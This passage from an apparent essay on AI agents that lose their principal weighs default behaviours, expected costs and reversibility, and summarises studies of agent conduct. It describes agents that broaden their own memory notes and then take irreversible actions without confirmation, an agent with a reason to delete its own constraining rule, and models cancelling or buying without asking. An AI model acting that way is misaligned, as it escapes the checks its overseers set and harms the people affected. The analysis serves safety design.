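
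The best person to choose among these is the owner, who knows what the clinic can't do without. Many owners will never think about it, so the developer also needs to supply a fallback for whatever they leave out. Similarly, the presumption in the German code applies only in case of doubt.

### A default the agent can revise

The agent is a poor choice to set the default, partly because its actions can change how it scores its options. Stuart Armstrong has argued that the stepwise baseline is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent's preferences at one time can conflict with its later ones.

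The car approaching a red light illustrates the problem. Suppose the agent compares each complete plan with doing nothing from that moment on, using absolute differences. While the car is parked, a plan to drive and then brake for the pedestrian gets a penalty of 0, and a plan to drive straight through gets 100. Once the car is moving, doing nothing leads to a collision, so braking gets a penalty of 100 and driving through gets 0. The agent would therefore give up some reward for automatic brakes while parked, then give up some to disconnect them once moving. An agent that adds up its step-by-step penalties in advance avoids this reversal, but only because it prefers the collision from the start.

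The clinic's agent could face the same reversal over its default. Before it orders any supplies, it might adopt a rule to cancel open orders if the owner disappears. Compared with a clinic that has no order, placing an order and then cancelling it scores 0, while letting it go through scores 40. Once the agent has placed the order, cancelling scores 40 and letting it go through scores 0. If the agent can edit its own rule, it then has a reason to delete the rule just before the rule would apply.

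The agent could revise the baseline even more easily if the baseline were its own routine. It could add the weekly credit line to that routine, and every new line would then score 0. Keeping the default as it was at the last approval, where the agent cannot edit it, prevents both.

Language-model agents already loosen their instructions without any such incentive. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the simulated user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction.

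Liang and colleagues then loaded the notes into new sessions with much higher stakes, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check before taking an irreversible action. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes also made agents skip checks that didn't require a human.

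An agent without a principal has to rely on permissions of this kind, and nobody will notice if its record of them is too broad. The users in the experiment were still present, so applying the result to principal loss is an inference. The result is a good reason to store the principal's own words instead of the agent's summary, although raw transcripts also increased unsafe actions, usually by less than summaries did.

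### Not knowing whether the principal will return

An agent also has to decide when its default applies, and silence rarely settles whether the principal is lost. Suppose a payment of 50 is due today and the owner has not been in touch for some time. If the owner returns, having halted costs 8 in late fees. If the owner is gone for good, having paid costs 50, because the money bought something nobody will use. The other two combinations cost nothing. If q is the chance that the owner returns, then

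expected cost of halting = 8q

expected cost of paying = 50(1 − q)

Halting is cheaper when 8q is less than 50(1 − q), that is, when q is below 50/58, or about 86%. So the agent should withhold the payment even if it thinks the owner will probably come back. At 80%, for example, halting costs 6.4 on average and paying costs 10. If the late fee were 40 instead of 8, the threshold would fall to 50/90, or about 56%.

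The agent still has to estimate q. Suppose it starts with a 2% suspicion that the owner is gone, and an owner who will return has a 20% chance of making contact on any given day. After k days of silence, the odds of a return are 49 × 0.8ᵏ to 1. They fall below the break-even odds of 6.25 to 1 on the tenth day. If the owner usually makes contact on half of all days, they fall below it on the third. If the owner has announced a month's holiday, ten days of silence are no evidence that the owner is gone. A small error about the owner's habits can therefore change the decision.

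Other processes don't require this estimate. The table compares the payment with the first freezer and the next credit line.

| Process | Cost of acting if the owner returns | Cost of acting if the owner is gone | Cost of halting if the owner returns | Cost of halting if the owner is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying 50 | 0 | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| Resetting the first freezer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Opening a credit line of 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

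Patients need the vaccine whether or not the owner returns, so resetting the freezer is better for any value of q. If the clinic has closed and nobody will use the doses, the resets are useless but do little harm. Leaving the credit line unopened is never worse than opening it, because an owner who returns can open it then.

This is a strong argument for setting a separate default for each process. If q is 50%, an agent that halts everything has an expected cost of 104, almost all from losing the vaccine. One that continues everything has an expected cost of 30, from the payment and the new debt. One that resets the freezer, stops borrowing and withholds the payment has an expected cost of 4. Only the decision about the payment depends on a guess about the owner, and the agent can often avoid guessing by asking for more time.

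### Recognising what cannot be undone

To apply such defaults by itself, an agent would have to know which of its actions are irreversible and treat them differently. Small open models do this inconsistently. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four effects: it computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient will have read it. They instructed the model to get confirmation before any irreversible action.

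Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, nevertheless took 94 such actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. Training on office tasks eliminated these violations in that setting. In an online shop with unfamiliar tools, however, the trained versions bought, cancelled or refunded things without asking 24 to 37 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 times for the original. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate confirming with the names of particular tools. Adding each tool's effect to its description lowered the count only from 24 to 19.

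Larger models also have trouble knowing when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should act on one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Models were no more careful when the task would have changed something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

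Liu and colleagues count a silent stop as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. For an agent with no user, stopping silently is a less serious fault than acting wrongly. Their models are also no longer the newest, and more recent ones do better in at least one respect.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. The search tool showed one reservation but reported two in total. On average, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either one.

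The new models' caution depended on a visible sign of trouble. When the tool returned only the first match, with no sign that there were others, they acted in 93 to 100% of runs. A note that other reservations might also match reduced this to between 3 and 14%. The owner's death produces no such note, so even a careful model may continue unless another system notifies it of the death.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a standard for when an agent may act. For every assumption behind the action, the agent must have checked that it holds, have the user's answer about it, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. An agent that has lost its principal can only check, because the other two options require a user. It can check whether a freezer is warm or an invoice is genuine, but it can't look up whether a dead owner would still want the supplies.

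Some agents do take reversibility into account when a tool states it clearly. In a smaller test, Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that an action could be undone and gave them a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted despite the count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs, and being able to undo an action is of little use if nobody knows it may need undoing.

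### Labels from outside the agent

A designer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by labelling the tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a task's reversibility as a property of its tools, known before the agent starts. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade tools on five levels, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can reverse, and have drafted grades for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. He helped design the scheme, so outsiders might well disagree more.

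Whether an action is reversible depends on circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi restored files from saved copies and found that this erased anything others had written in the meantime. Their definition of full reversibility also requires that whoever would undo the action already has the authority to do so. If only the clinic's owner could return supplies for a refund, an order that was reversible in April may be irreversible after the owner's death in May. Reversibility labels made for a supervised agent therefore need rechecking before anyone applies them to an agent that has lost its principal.

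The scheme treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible, and by default its software requires approval before such a call. That is sensible while somebody can answer. But the clinic's freezer control is probably not among the 536 tools, so the daily reset would wait for approval from an owner who has died, and the vaccine would spoil.

Labelling the freezer control correctly would fix this case but not the wider problem, because the labels apply only to what an agent does. A missed reset involves no tool call, so it has no label and triggers no request for approval, even though it permanently ruins 100 doses. Labelling tools therefore cannot replace an advance list of urgent processes.
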